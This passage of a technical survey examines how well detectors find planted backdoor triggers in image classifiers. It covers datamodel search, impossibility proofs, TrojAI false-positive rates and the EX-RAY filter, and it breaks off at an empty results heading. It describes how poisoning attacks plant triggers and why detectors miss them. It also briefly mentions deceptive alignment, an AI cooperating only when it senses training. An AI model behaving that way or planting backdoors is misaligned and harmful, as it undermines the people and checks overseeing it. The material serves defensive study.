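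The feature to measure is not known in advance, so a detector needs a way to search for it. Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a network's margin on one example based on which other examples were in the training set. Their weights estimate how much each training example raises the margin on each of the others. Planted examples raise one another's margins a great deal, so the detector looks for a group with a large total effect on its own members. An exact search would take too long, so the detector runs a greedy search from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten group sizes and scores every example by how often it ends up in the chosen group.

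They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four with false labels and four with correct ones, training 100,000 small ResNets for each. They first used the true list of planted examples to check the assumption. In seven experiments, the estimated strengths ranked a random planted example above a random ordinary one at least 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

In the remaining experiment, the figure was 60.9%. The attacker had altered 5% of the images, and a random half of the data already contained so many of them that adding more had no effect, so the curve *g* had levelled off and the strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets containing 30% of the data raised the figure to 99.34%. This is a reasonable fix, but the researchers knew where the planted examples were and could see that the method had missed them, whereas a user would not know that half was too large a share.

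Without the list, the search ranked planted examples above ordinary ones 74.4% to 95.5% of the time. Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring tenth of the training images (a fifth in the difficult case) and retrained. Attack success rates fell from between 15.66% and 99.21% to at most 3.56%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The method is a good defence against these attacks, but it does not establish that anyone planted a trigger. It removed 5,000 of the 50,000 training images when the attacker had altered 750 (1.5%), so at least 4,250 of the removed images were ordinary. It would also remove 5,000 images from an untouched training set.

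### When the strongest feature is natural

The rule of flagging the strongest feature would flag a natural one in a training set that nobody has tampered with. Even in a tampered set, a natural feature could be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues answer that such a feature would make a more effective trigger than the planted one, so there is no reason for a defence to flag the planted one instead.

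This is a fair answer for a user who wants to know how someone could manipulate the network, but it does not help one who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the data.

The answer also assumes that a strong feature can work as a trigger, but the definition of strength doesn't guarantee this. Strength measures how much examples with a feature help the network classify other examples with that feature. With a false-label attack, those examples come from many classes and share only the trigger, so high strength does mean that the trigger overrides everything else in the picture. With a rare dog breed, the examples are whole pictures of the dog. The breed may be a very strong feature even if no small piece of it would make the network classify a picture of a car as a dog. The rule could then remove the photographs the network needs to recognise the breed, without removing any trigger.

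### From training sets to trained networks

If two histories produce the same training set, they also produce the same range of possible networks, so a scanner that has only the network cannot tell the histories apart any better than a detector that has the data.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this argument in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their model, an attacker replaces a share of the training examples, and the detector receives the trained network and some clean examples. They compare it with a better-informed detector that is given the training set and the exact distribution of clean data. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any such better-informed detector, some combination of clean data and attack reduces it to guessing. The less informed detector, which is in the position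 of a scanner, must therefore fail too.

The number of possible digital images is finite, but a universal detector would still need far too much training data. For images in the format of CIFAR-10, Pichler and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 10% would require at least $10^{3697}$ training examples, even if planted and clean examples barely overlapped.

The proof covers the worst case over all possible kinds of data, most of which look nothing like photographs, so it does not predict how often a scanner will be wrong about real image networks and known attacks. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings, but their proof means that a scanner's success against one collection of attacks does not guarantee success against an attacker who knows how the scanner works. They also observe that almost all published defences were tested only on tampered networks,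 so their false positive rates are unknown.

The impossibility result for training data also applies to scanners of trained networks, but a scanner cannot use feature strength, because measuring it requires retraining on many subsets of the data. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, shows that an attacker can also leave the data clean and alter the weights directly, a case that arguments about training sets do not cover.

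### A game in which the attacker cannot choose the trigger

Detection becomes possible under other conditions. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1. The attacker first picks a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*. Chance then picks the trigger $x^*$, a single input drawn from that distribution. Finally, the attacker picks a tampered function $f^*$ from the same class of functions, which must satisfy

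$$\Pr\big[f^*(x)\ne f(x)\big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*)$$

The tampered function $f^*$ agrees with the original $f$ almost everywhere but differs on the trigger. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which. This is easier than scanning because the defender has a particular input to judge. Cryptographers have shown that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can find by examining the network alone.

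The order of the moves matters. Suppose every function outputs 1 on exactly one special input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger $x^*$ before choosing *f* could make $x^*$ the special input of the original function and give the tampered function a different, random one. The tampering would then remove an existing backdoor. Whether the function was original or tampered with, the defender would almost always see a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input. As in the thought experiment with the hats, the two cases would differ only in which function came first, so the defender could only guess.

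Drawing the trigger at random after *f* is fixed breaks this symmetry. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is then

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and Θ hides a constant factor. If *d* is 1,000, the defender can nearly always detect a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, but perhaps not one that changes one in a thousand.

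The defender wins by relearning the function. It labels a small sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and checks the new function's answer on the suspect input. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. Small samples are unlikely to include an input where $f^*$ differs from $f$, so the relearned functions usually give $f$'s answer. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender reports a backdoor.

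Such a vote could, in principle, tell a planted trigger from a natural one. A network relearned from ordinary images would lack the planted association, but it would probably still respond to class-specific natural triggers, as networks trained on different samples of CIFAR-10 did to Tao and colleagues' patches. This is an inference from the proof. Christiano and colleagues did not test it, and their exact procedure takes exponential time.

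For some functions, the defender can detect a trigger without learning anything. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. Suppose that the inputs are uniformly random bits, that the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and that tampering may change the answer for at most one input in $2^{40}$. If the original tree asks *a* questions about the trigger and the tampered tree asks *b*, the two trees disagree on every input that gives the same answers to all those questions. These make up at least one input in $2^{a+b}$, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. A randomly chosen trigger has at most about a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions in the original tree, so it almost certainly needs more than 20 in the tampered tree. The defender can therefore detect it by counting the questions.

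Larger classes of functions are harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender of moderate-sized logical circuits can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof relies on scrambling the circuit to hide where the attacker changed it. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction.

Two of the game's conditions avoid the problem of natural triggers. First, tampering must change the original function's answer on the trigger, so a pattern that already worked in the clean network does not count as a backdoor. Second, the trigger is random, so the attacker cannot choose a hat or antlers. The positive results show how much a defender gains from an assumption about the attack, but they do not refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because real attackers choose their triggers.

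Christiano and colleagues see a similar gap in their own application. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. Like a natural trigger, such behaviour would come from the training process rather than from an attacker with a random trigger, and relearning might reproduce either one.

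### Other patterns that work in a tampered network

Some patterns that act as triggers may be neither planted nor natural. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that planting one trigger also makes a network respond to many other patterns, which they call alternative triggers.

They explain this using the network's last-layer features. They average these features over clean images and over the same images with the planted trigger, and call the difference the "backdoor direction". In a CIFAR-10 network whose planted trigger was a white square, they shifted the features of 100 clean images along this direction without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance, and to nearly 100% after the full distance. A pixel change other than the trigger should have the same effect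 if it shifts the features the same way.

To find such changes, they adjusted each image so that the network assigned it to the target class and its features moved along the backdoor direction, changing no pixel value by more than 32/255. Across three datasets, two architectures and four kinds of planted trigger, this worked on 63.44% to 100% of images. It often still worked after the network was repaired. On CIFAR-10, two published repair methods reduced the planted triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21%, but newly computed patterns had success rates of 63% to 87% on the repaired networks.

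These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The patterns are computed separately for each image, so they are closer to adversarial examples than to triggers. Clean networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and the study has no comparison that would separate this vulnerability from the effect of the backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested the planted patterns on clean networks, found no effect, and concluded that clean networks have no inherent backdoor region. But they did not search clean networks for alternative triggers, and Tao and colleagues found strong natural patches in all 20 of the clean CIFAR-10 networks they searched.

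Abad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target class does not prove a pattern uses the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction did about as well as their search. The search favours patterns that follow this direction, but following it may not be enough to identify the backdoor. The last layer scores the target class with a single list of weights, so a shift in the features that raises the score is likely to lie partly along the backdoor direction, whatever caused it. Their formal definition of the backdoor region also includes every set of features that the network assigns to the target class, so it covers genuine members of the class.

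Neural Cleanse recovered small masks in place of two much larger planted triggers, which is better evidence that a single pattern can replace the planted one. But nobody checked whether the same patterns would have worked before the tampering.

Abad and colleagues conclude that detection is easier than people assumed, because a defender can find any pattern that activates the backdoor and doesn't need the original trigger. But if any pattern that leads to the target class counts as evidence of a backdoor, so do natural triggers. A recovered pattern might work only because a trigger was planted, even if it looks nothing like a typical planted trigger. It is also possible that a pattern recovered from a tampered network would have worked without the tampering.

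Some patterns depend on both natural features and the planted trigger. In the earlier three-feature example, the tampered cat weights were (4,1,5) and the dog weights were (1,4,0). The dog picture (1,3,0) scored 7 for cat and 13 for dog. Adding (1,0,1) raises the cat score to 16 and the dog score to 14, so the network classifies the picture as a cat. The cat-like part of the pattern closes 3 points of the 6-point gap and the yellow square closes 5, so neither is enough alone. The shortest pattern that closes the gap is a multiple of (3,−3,5), which also combines natural features with the planted one.

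In the clean network, with cat weights of (4,1,0), the pattern (1,0,1) gives 11 for cat and 14 for dog, so the output is still "dog". Comparing the two networks shows that the pattern works only because of the tampering, even though half of it is natural. A scanner usually has no clean copy of the network, so methods for separating planted triggers from natural ones need a substitute for that comparison.

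## How often scanners flag clean networks

Scanners can mistake natural triggers for planted ones, but only tests on networks known to be clean can show how often this happens. Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme to develop scanners for networks that organisations buy or download. IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services, began the programme in 2020.

### The TrojAI tests

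The test networks came mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. Over the programme, the testers trained 19,264 networks and planted triggers in about half of them. In each round, research teams received labelled networks to practise on and submitted their scanners as software. NIST ran the scanners on networks the teams had never seen, and each scanner returned a probability that someone had tampered with each network. Since the testers had trained the networks, they knew which were clean and could count the false positives.

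*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes false positives as "a major issue" throughout the programme. Natural triggers were only one possible cause. Many false positives came from ordinary errors, because a network that regularly confuses two classes behaves much like one with a planted trigger between them. The testers tried to limit the problem by making the networks very accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as practical. The teams also added filters to their scanners, but the problem persisted.

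The second round, in 2020, provides the most detailed figures for clean image networks. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, the training set contained 1,104 networks, half of them clean. Each network recognised 5 to 25 invented traffic signs, pasted onto photographs of roads, with more than 99% accuracy. The planted triggers were either coloured polygons on the sign or photo filters over the whole picture. A trigger could work on one class, two classes or all of them, and scanners had 10 or 20 example pictures per class.

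### Network #123

Network #123 in this set is the clean one mentioned earlier, whose two blue octagonal signs differ only in a small symbol. Liu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse and ABS both wrongly flagged it as having a backdoor.

Network #7, from the same round, does have a backdoor, and its planted trigger is a purple polygon. ABS recovered a patch much smaller than the sign and correctly reported the network as backdoored. In both networks, ABS had found a small patch that turns one class into another, so patch size did not help distinguish them.

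Better training would not have prevented the false positive on network #123. The two octagonal signs differ only in the symbol, so any network that distinguishes them has to respond to it.

Such pairs can cause many false positives even if they are rare. A network with 25 classes has 600 ordered pairs of victim and target. If each pair independently had a 0.1% chance of having a small natural trigger, a network with 5 classes would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one, and a network with 25 classes about a 45% chance.

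### False positives in round 2

Liu and colleagues write that up to 40% of the 552 clean training networks in round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. They do not explain how they got this figure, but it closely matches the false positive rate of ABS in their main experiment, where they limited patches to 900 pixels. They also tested Neural Cleanse and a scanner from a team at the research institute SRI. The SRI scanner inverts triggers and then applies a classifier trained on labelled networks, and they tested it with and without that classifier.

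| Scanner | Tampered networks flagged | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ABS, searching for patches | 254 of 276 (92%) | 218 of 552 (39%) |
| ABS, searching for photo filters | 260 of 276 (94%) | 293 of 552 (53%) |
| Neural Cleanse | 180 of 252 (71%) | 332 of 552 (60%) |
| SRI, trigger inversion only | 164 of 252 (65%) | 272 of 552 (49%) |
| SRI, with trained classifier | 120 of 146 (82%) | 17 of 158 (11%) |

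Neural Cleanse flagged clean networks almost as often as tampered ones, so a flag was little evidence of tampering here. The SRI classifier did far better, but it could learn what the round's planted triggers were like by training on 800 networks from that round, which a user with only one unfamiliar network cannot do.

Liu and colleagues also set the limit high enough that ABS would miss few tampered networks, because they wanted many natural triggers on which to test EX-RAY, their method for filtering them out. The 39% is therefore the error rate of one scanner at a permissive setting.

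Some of the patterns a scanner finds work only on the pictures used to find them, so the number of clean networks flagged also isn't a count of natural triggers. In round 4, scanners had only 2 to 5 clean pictures instead of 10 to 20. With a limit of 1,200 pixels, ABS flagged 355 of the 504 clean networks, or 70%. Liu and colleagues attribute this rate to the shortage of pictures, which makes it easy to find a pattern that happens to work on all of them. If such a pattern fails on new pictures, the false positive is due to the search, not to a natural trigger.

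### Larger triggers and the limit on size

Suppose a scanner flags a network whenever it finds a working pattern no larger than a limit *L*. If *s* is the size of the smallest pattern that works in the network, a perfect search flags the network exactly when

$$s \le L$$

Raising *L* can catch more backdoors, but it can also add false positives. A single limit could separate tampered networks from clean ones only if every tampered network had a smaller *s* than every clean one.

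In round 2, the sizes overlapped. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted polygons, ABS flagged the more than 400 clean networks mentioned earlier. That is over 72% of the total, although such a patch covers only about 6.4% of the image. (The limit doesn't always have to be as large as the planted trigger, because a smaller pattern may set off the same backdoor.)

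Some attacks use triggers much larger than these polygons. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on three such attacks (composite, reflection and hidden-trigger) and raised the limit to suit each one. In a hidden-trigger attack, the attacker slightly alters training pictures of the target class so that their internal features resemble those of victim-class pictures stamped with the trigger. The trigger itself never appears in the training pictures. This is harder than stamping them directly, and on ImageNet the trigger needs to be about 60 × 60 pixels to work well.

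| Attack | Limit on trigger size | Tampered networks flagged | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, CIFAR-10 | 600 pixels (59% of the image) | 5 of 5 | 20 of 20 |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 256 pixels (25%) | 5 of 5 | 17 of 20 |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 4,000 pixels (8%) | 6 of 6 | 16 of 17 |

The samples are small, but the result is clear. ABS flagged every tampered network and nearly every clean one. The composite row is the least surprising, since a patch that covers more than half of a picture can simply show the target class. The ImageNet row is more troubling, because the limit of 4,000 pixels is only 8% of the image. ABS had also flagged only 7 of 17 clean networks from the same public collection in an earlier test for ordinary patch triggers.

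### Clean networks that half the teams misjudged

Reese and colleagues measured false positives differently. They took each team's best scanner and, for each network in the withheld test sets, worked out the share of teams that had judged it correctly. A probability of 0.5 or more counted as a report of tampering. They call a clean network that at least half the teams got wrong a "natural vulnerability candidate". In most rounds, including those on text, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were candidates. The rounds on image classification gave these results:

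| Round | Clean networks tested | Misjudged by at least half the teams | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 2 | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 144 | 11 | 8% |
| 4 | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 11 | 108 | 1 | 1% |

The round 2 figure of 2 in 72, or about 3%, is far below the 40% that Liu and colleagues report. The two figures come from different sets of networks, but this probably explains little of the gap, because NIST generated the training and test networks in the same way. The choice of scanners matters more. Liu and colleagues ran ABS at a permissive setting without a filter, whereas Reese and colleagues used each team's most successful submission, which could include any filters the team had developed.

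The criterion also greatly affects the count. If four teams each wrongly flagged a different quarter of the clean networks, every team would have a false positive rate of 25%, but no network would be misjudged by half the teams, so there would be no candidates. The 2 of 72 therefore doesn't mean that a typical scanner had a false positive rate of 3%.

Agreement between scanners also doesn't prove that a network has an unusual property. If four scanners each flagged 10% of the clean networks at random, about 5% of the networks would get two or more flags. Across the five image rounds, 27 of 518 clean networks were candidates, which is also about 5%. Chance alone could therefore produce counts of this size, although this is only an illustration because the number of teams and their error rates varied.

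### What the misjudged networks had in common

Reese and colleagues used a permutation test to look for properties that the candidates shared. For each recorded property, such as the number of classes or the strength of adversarial training, the test asks whether the candidates look like a random draw from all the clean networks in the round. It compares two groups *A* and *B* by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

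$$D(A,B) = \max_x |F_A(x)-F_B(x)|$$

where $F_A(x)$ is the share of group *A* with a value of at most *x*. If one in six candidates has a training strength of at most 4, compared with four in six of another group, the distance is at least 0.5. The researchers drew 10,000 random groups of the same size as the group of candidates and calculated the candidates' average distance from them. They then calculated each random group's average distance from the other random groups. A property counted as significant if the candidates' average was larger than those of 95% of the random groups.

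In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training passed the test. This strength is how far the training procedure was allowed to alter each picture, and most of the candidates had the strongest setting available. The number of classes did not pass, although networks with more classes have more pairs in which a natural trigger could occur. With only six candidates, the test could easily have missed an effect of the number of classes.

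Adversarial training and the dataset were also significant in round 5. Half of that round's 36 candidates had been trained on just one of the 11 datasets, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. Candidates were similarly concentrated in rounds 6 and 9, but all three rounds involved text, so they provide no evidence that particular image datasets lead to false positives. Reese and colleagues add that scanners may simply generalise poorly to networks trained on an unusual dataset.

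The link with adversarial training is unexpected, because IARPA introduced such training in round 3 to push classes further apart and suppress natural triggers. Liu and colleagues found that ABS had a lower false positive rate in round 3 than in round 2. Both findings could be correct if adversarial training reduces false positives for ABS overall, but several scanners at once still misclassify the most strongly trained networks. Reese and colleagues also found an association between adversarial training and how well scanners detected tampered networks, so strong adversarial training may make scanners less reliable in general without creating natural triggers.

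None of these associations appeared in every round, and scanners correctly judged many clean networks with the same settings. Testing many properties at the 95% level will also produce some significant results by chance, about one for every 20 properties unrelated to the errors. Reese and colleagues caution that they have not shown that any setting causes the errors, or that the misjudged networks contain natural triggers.

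### Searching for natural triggers directly

The researchers also looked for natural triggers in the round 11 networks, which classified traffic signs. For each network, they chose a victim class at random and optimised a patch to make the network misread pictures of that class in a consistent way. They repeated this five times from random starting points. They placed the patches either in the top right corner of the picture or on the sign, in three sizes. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5–15% of it, like the planted polygons. For a fair comparison, the researchers also rebuilt the process that generated the training pictures, so that each patch underwent the same kinds of alteration as a planted trigger.

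Large patches worked well on both clean and tampered networks. A 48 × 48 pixel patch in the corner of a 256 × 256 picture seemed to act as the main sign. At 16 × 16 pixels, the median success rate of corner patches was usually below 20%, and small patches on the sign did better.

Some small patches on the signs of tampered networks had success rates above 80%, and many of these were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. When the victim class had a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches led to the same target class as that trigger, and most of them looked like it. Among patches that shared neither a victim nor a target class with a planted trigger, success rates were similar in clean and tampered networks. None of the small sign patches in this group had a success rate above 80%, whereas planted triggers were almost always fully effective.

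The patch's content also mattered. In the corner, plain black patches and random noise had no effect at any size, and a picture of an unfamiliar sign had much less effect than an optimised patch. On the sign, black patches sometimes worked, perhaps because they covered something the network needed, but optimised patches always worked best.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers exist but are weaker than planted ones and did not seem to distort the programme's results. This is reasonable for typical pairs of classes in these networks, but a scanner looks for the most vulnerable pair. The experiment tried at most five randomly chosen victim classes per network, so it could easily miss a pair like the two octagons. It was also originally meant to show whether the clean networks that scanners misjudged were the ones with strong patches. Round 11 had only one clean network that half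 the teams got wrong, far too few to measure this relationship.

A separate experiment looked for shortcuts learned from the training data. In the researchers' example, a network learns to associate sports fields with schools, and someone builds a football pitch on a military base to disguise it. To look for such weaknesses, they trained a vision transformer on more than a million satellite pictures in about 60 categories, reaching 67% accuracy. For each category, they split the pictures by cloud cover, hour, month or geographical zone and compared the error rates *p* and *p'* of the two groups:

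$$z = \frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac1n+\frac1{n'}\right)}}$$

Here *n* and *n'* are the numbers of pictures in the two groups, and *p*\* is the error rate for both groups together. A *z* far from zero means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. For military facilities, *z* was −14.3 for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 compared with the rest, and −15.5 for pictures from five neighbouring geographical zones compared with the rest.

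These scores are too large to be explained by trying many ways to split the pictures, but they reflect certainty that a difference exists more than the size of that difference. For example, error rates of 35% and 30% give a *z* of about 7.5 with 10,000 pictures in each group and about 15 with 40,000. The method also counts any error, whichever class the network chooses, so a high score does not identify a trigger with a target class. The researchers left testing whether scanners flag networks with high scores more often for future work.

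### What a flag is worth when tampering is rare

About half of TrojAI's networks had planted triggers. If tampering is much rarer among the networks an organisation actually scans, a flag means much less. Let π be the share of networks with a planted trigger, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

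Suppose 100 of 10,000 networks are tampered with. A scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of clean networks raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags 40% of clean networks, it raises 3,960 false alarms, and about 2% of all its alarms are correct. The next table shows how the percentage of correct alarms changes with the share of tampered networks, for a scanner that catches 90% of them.

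| Networks tampered with | Correct alarms if *f* = 10% | Correct alarms if *f* = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 1% | 8% | 2% |

The two false positive rates are close to those of the SRI classifier and ABS in round 2. The 1% is an assumption, but a scanner that looks dependable in a competition can still raise mostly false alarms elsewhere.

If 1% of networks are tampered with, a scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 0.9%, it would have to scan about 330 clean networks without a false alarm. At the same confidence level, a scanner that flagged none of the 72 clean test networks in round 2 could still have a false positive rate of up to about 4%.

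## Methods for telling planted from natural triggers

A scanner that recovers a small pattern usually has no clean copy of the network to test it on, so several methods instead check which features the pattern uses. They assume that a natural trigger works through features that already distinguish the target class, such as a junco's beak, while a planted trigger works through features that real members of the class lack. If this assumption holds, a few clean pictures of the class are enough to tell the two apart. Every detector needs assumptions about the data or the attack, and this one replaces the older assumption that planted triggers are small.

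### How EX-RAY compares features

EX-RAY starts where a scanner such as ABS stops, with a recovered trigger that sends pictures of a victim class *V* to a target class *T*. It first looks for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the difference between the two classes. Take one picture from each class and run both through the network up to a late layer, which gives two lists of activations, $a_V$ and $a_T$. A mask *M* holds a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron and sets how much of its activation to copy from the other picture. If *h* is the rest of the network, the mask has to satisfy two conditions:

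$$h\big((1-M)\cdot a_V + M\cdot a_T\big) = T$$
$$h\big((1-M)\cdot a_T + M\cdot a_V\big) = V$$

Copying the selected activations from the target picture into the victim picture must make the network classify the victim picture as *T*, and copying in the other direction must make it classify the target picture as *V*. A mask of all ones swaps every activation, so it meets both conditions whenever the network classifies both pictures correctly. The search starts from this mask and shrinks the sum of its entries by gradient descent, with a heavy penalty whenever either condition fails. Liu and colleagues find one mask for the two classes by pairing the available pictures at random and fitting the mask to all the pairs together.

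EX-RAY then runs the same search on a different pair of sets, the victim pictures and the same pictures stamped with the recovered trigger. The first mask, $M_1$, shows which neurons separate the two classes, and the second, $M_2$, shows which neurons the trigger acts through. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > 0.8 \cdot \min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big)$$

where the left side adds up the smaller of the two mask values for each neuron. Suppose a layer has five neurons and $M_1$ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). A trigger with the mask (0, 0, 0.9, 0.2, 1) has an overlap of 1.9 with it. The smaller mask has a sum of 2, so the overlap is 95% and the trigger counts as natural. A trigger with the mask (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2) has an overlap of only 0.2, or 10%, and counts as planted.

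Two masks can differ and still have the same effect, partly because the search involves chance. EX-RAY therefore also tests each mask in the other's place, using $M_1$ to swap plain and stamped victim pictures and $M_2$ to swap victim and target pictures. If the predictions change as intended more than 80% of the time in every case, EX-RAY counts the trigger as natural even if the masks overlap little. It classifies the network as clean if all the recovered triggers are natural.

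Searching in both directions matters because there is more than one way to turn a *V* into a *T*. For example, a pattern can make a network classify a dog as a cat by adding cat-like features or by hiding dog-like ones. A search in one direction might find the added features for the pictures and the hidden ones for the trigger, and so miss what the pictures and trigger have in common. This happened in a clean network from the third TrojAI round. The recovered trigger looked like the target sign's central symbol, but the two one-directional masks shared only one neuron. The two-directional masks overlapped much more.

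### EX-RAY's results

Liu and colleagues used EX-RAY to filter the reports that ABS produced at its permissive setting. The table shows what EX-RAY removed. In rounds 2 to 4 of TrojAI, they tested planted polygons and planted photo filters separately, using the same clean networks for both.

| Networks and planted triggers | False positives removed | Correct detections lost | Clean networks still flagged |
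|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 91% | 22% | 3% |
| Round 2, filters | 89% | 22% | 6% |
| Round 3, polygons | 78% | 15% | 9% |
| Round 3, filters | 88% | 30% | 8% |
| Round 4, polygons | 85% | 23% | 11% |
| Round 4, filters | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| ImageNet, patches | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The filter removed 78–100% of the false positives, but it also discarded up to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. The perfect result on ImageNet is based on only 7 tampered and 17 clean networks.

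Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common tampering is. If 1% of networks were tampered with, about 17% of alarms would be correct after filtering, compared with 2% before, based on the round 2 figures for polygons. A user who is more concerned about missed backdoors than false alarms might still prefer the unfiltered list.

The number of backdoored networks missed also depends on which layer the masks come from. In round 2, with masks from a middle layer, the method still flagged 215 of the 276 networks with planted polygons, with 54 false positives. The second-to-last convolutional layer, which Liu and colleagues normally used, gave 198 correct detections and 19 false positives, and the last convolutional layer gave 141 and 6.

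They also entered a tuned version of ABS with EX-RAY in the competition, where they did not know which test networks were clean. TrojAI measures accuracy partly by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen tampered network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adding EX-RAY raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. The combination ranked first in rounds 2 and 4 at the time, which is good evidence that the gain did not come only from tuning on the practice networks.

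EX-RAY also works with other scanners. In round 2, it cut Neural Cleanse's false positives from 332 to 73, but the number of backdoors found fell from 180 to 127. With the SRI team's trained classifier, it removed 8 of 17 false positives and lost one correct detection.

### Comparison with simpler filters

A simpler approach is to check whether stamped victim pictures have nearly the same activations as genuine target pictures. A natural trigger should bring the two closer than a planted one. But in the two TrojAI networks discussed earlier, the distance was 0.59 for the planted purple polygon and 0.74 for the natural pattern on the octagonal signs, so a rule based on distance would mislabel both. Many of the neurons in the comparison have little to do with telling the two classes apart.

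Attribution methods try to fix this by estimating how much each neuron contributes to an answer. DeepLift compares activations with those for a reference input, and occlusion blanks neurons out. Liu and colleagues measured the distance again using only the 10% of neurons that each method rated most important. With DeepLift, the distances for the same two networks were almost equal, at 0.22 and 0.21. They argue that attribution finds neurons that matter for a class, whereas EX-RAY finds those that matter for choosing between two classes.

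The next table compares the filters on the round 2 polygons, where ABS had 254 correct detections and 218 false positives.

| Filter | Correct detections kept | False positives left |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between all activations | 188 | 93 |
| Distance, neurons chosen by occlusion | 173 | 24 |
| Distance, neurons chosen by DeepLift | 152 | 11 |
| EX-RAY, victim to target only | 157 | 19 |
| EX-RAY, both directions | 198 | 19 |

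The full EX-RAY kept the most detections, and only DeepLift left fewer false positives. Searching in only one direction left as many false positives as the full method and lost 41 more backdoors. EX-RAY was moderately more accurate overall than attribution, at 88% against 85% for occlusion. Two thirds of these networks were clean, so a scanner that never flagged anything would score 67%. On the ImageNet networks, the plain distance did as well as EX-RAY.

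### Class subspace orthogonalization

EX-RAY is applied to a trigger after a scanner has found it. Yang and colleagues instead change the search so that it avoids the class's own features, a method they call class subspace orthogonalization. They reason that a backdoor's target class gets its high score from both its intrinsic features and the planted trigger, while other classes have only their intrinsic features. Suppressing the intrinsic features should therefore leave a high score only for the target class.

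The argument is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose a scanner looks for the input of length 1 that scores highest for each class. That input points in the same direction as the class's weight vector, and its score is the vector's length. In the tampered network from the earlier example, the cat weights are (4,1,5) and the dog weights are (1,4,0), so the highest scores are about 6.5 for cat and 4.1 for dog. Cat has the higher score, but a class can have large weights either because of tampering or because its members are easy to recognise.

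Now suppose the input must be perpendicular to every clean picture of the class. Clean cat pictures differ in their first two numbers, but the third, which records the yellow square, is always zero, so the input can only have the form (0,0,*z*). Only the third cat weight then contributes, and the cat score falls from 6.5 to 5. Dog pictures also have a third number of zero, so the same rule removes all of the dog weights and leaves a score of 0. In the clean network, both scores are 0.

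This relies on the template expansion, which writes a class's weights in terms of its own training examples. If training also subtracts examples of other classes, a clean class can still have a nonzero score.

Deep networks need an approximation. Let $S_a(x)$ be the activations of the last convolutional layer for an image *x*, and $S_b$ the part of the network that turns them into scores. For each class *k*, Yang and colleagues learn a mask $v_k$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each activation, by minimising

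$$\sum_{x\in D_k}\Big[\ell\big(k, S_b(v_k\cdot S_a(x))\big) - \ell\big(k, S_b((1-v_k)\cdot S_a(x))\big)\Big]$$

over a small set $D_k$ of clean pictures, normally ten. The first term is small if the network can still recognise the class from the activations that the mask keeps. The second rewards masks that leave the network unable to recognise it from the rest. The activations that the mask keeps represent the class's intrinsic features.

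The scanner then runs its usual search with an added penalty. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the candidate input's activations and the masked activations of the clean pictures, with negative values counted as zero. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The penalty discourages the search from using intrinsic features but does not forbid it, so a clean class usually keeps some of its score.

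### Results by scanner and dataset

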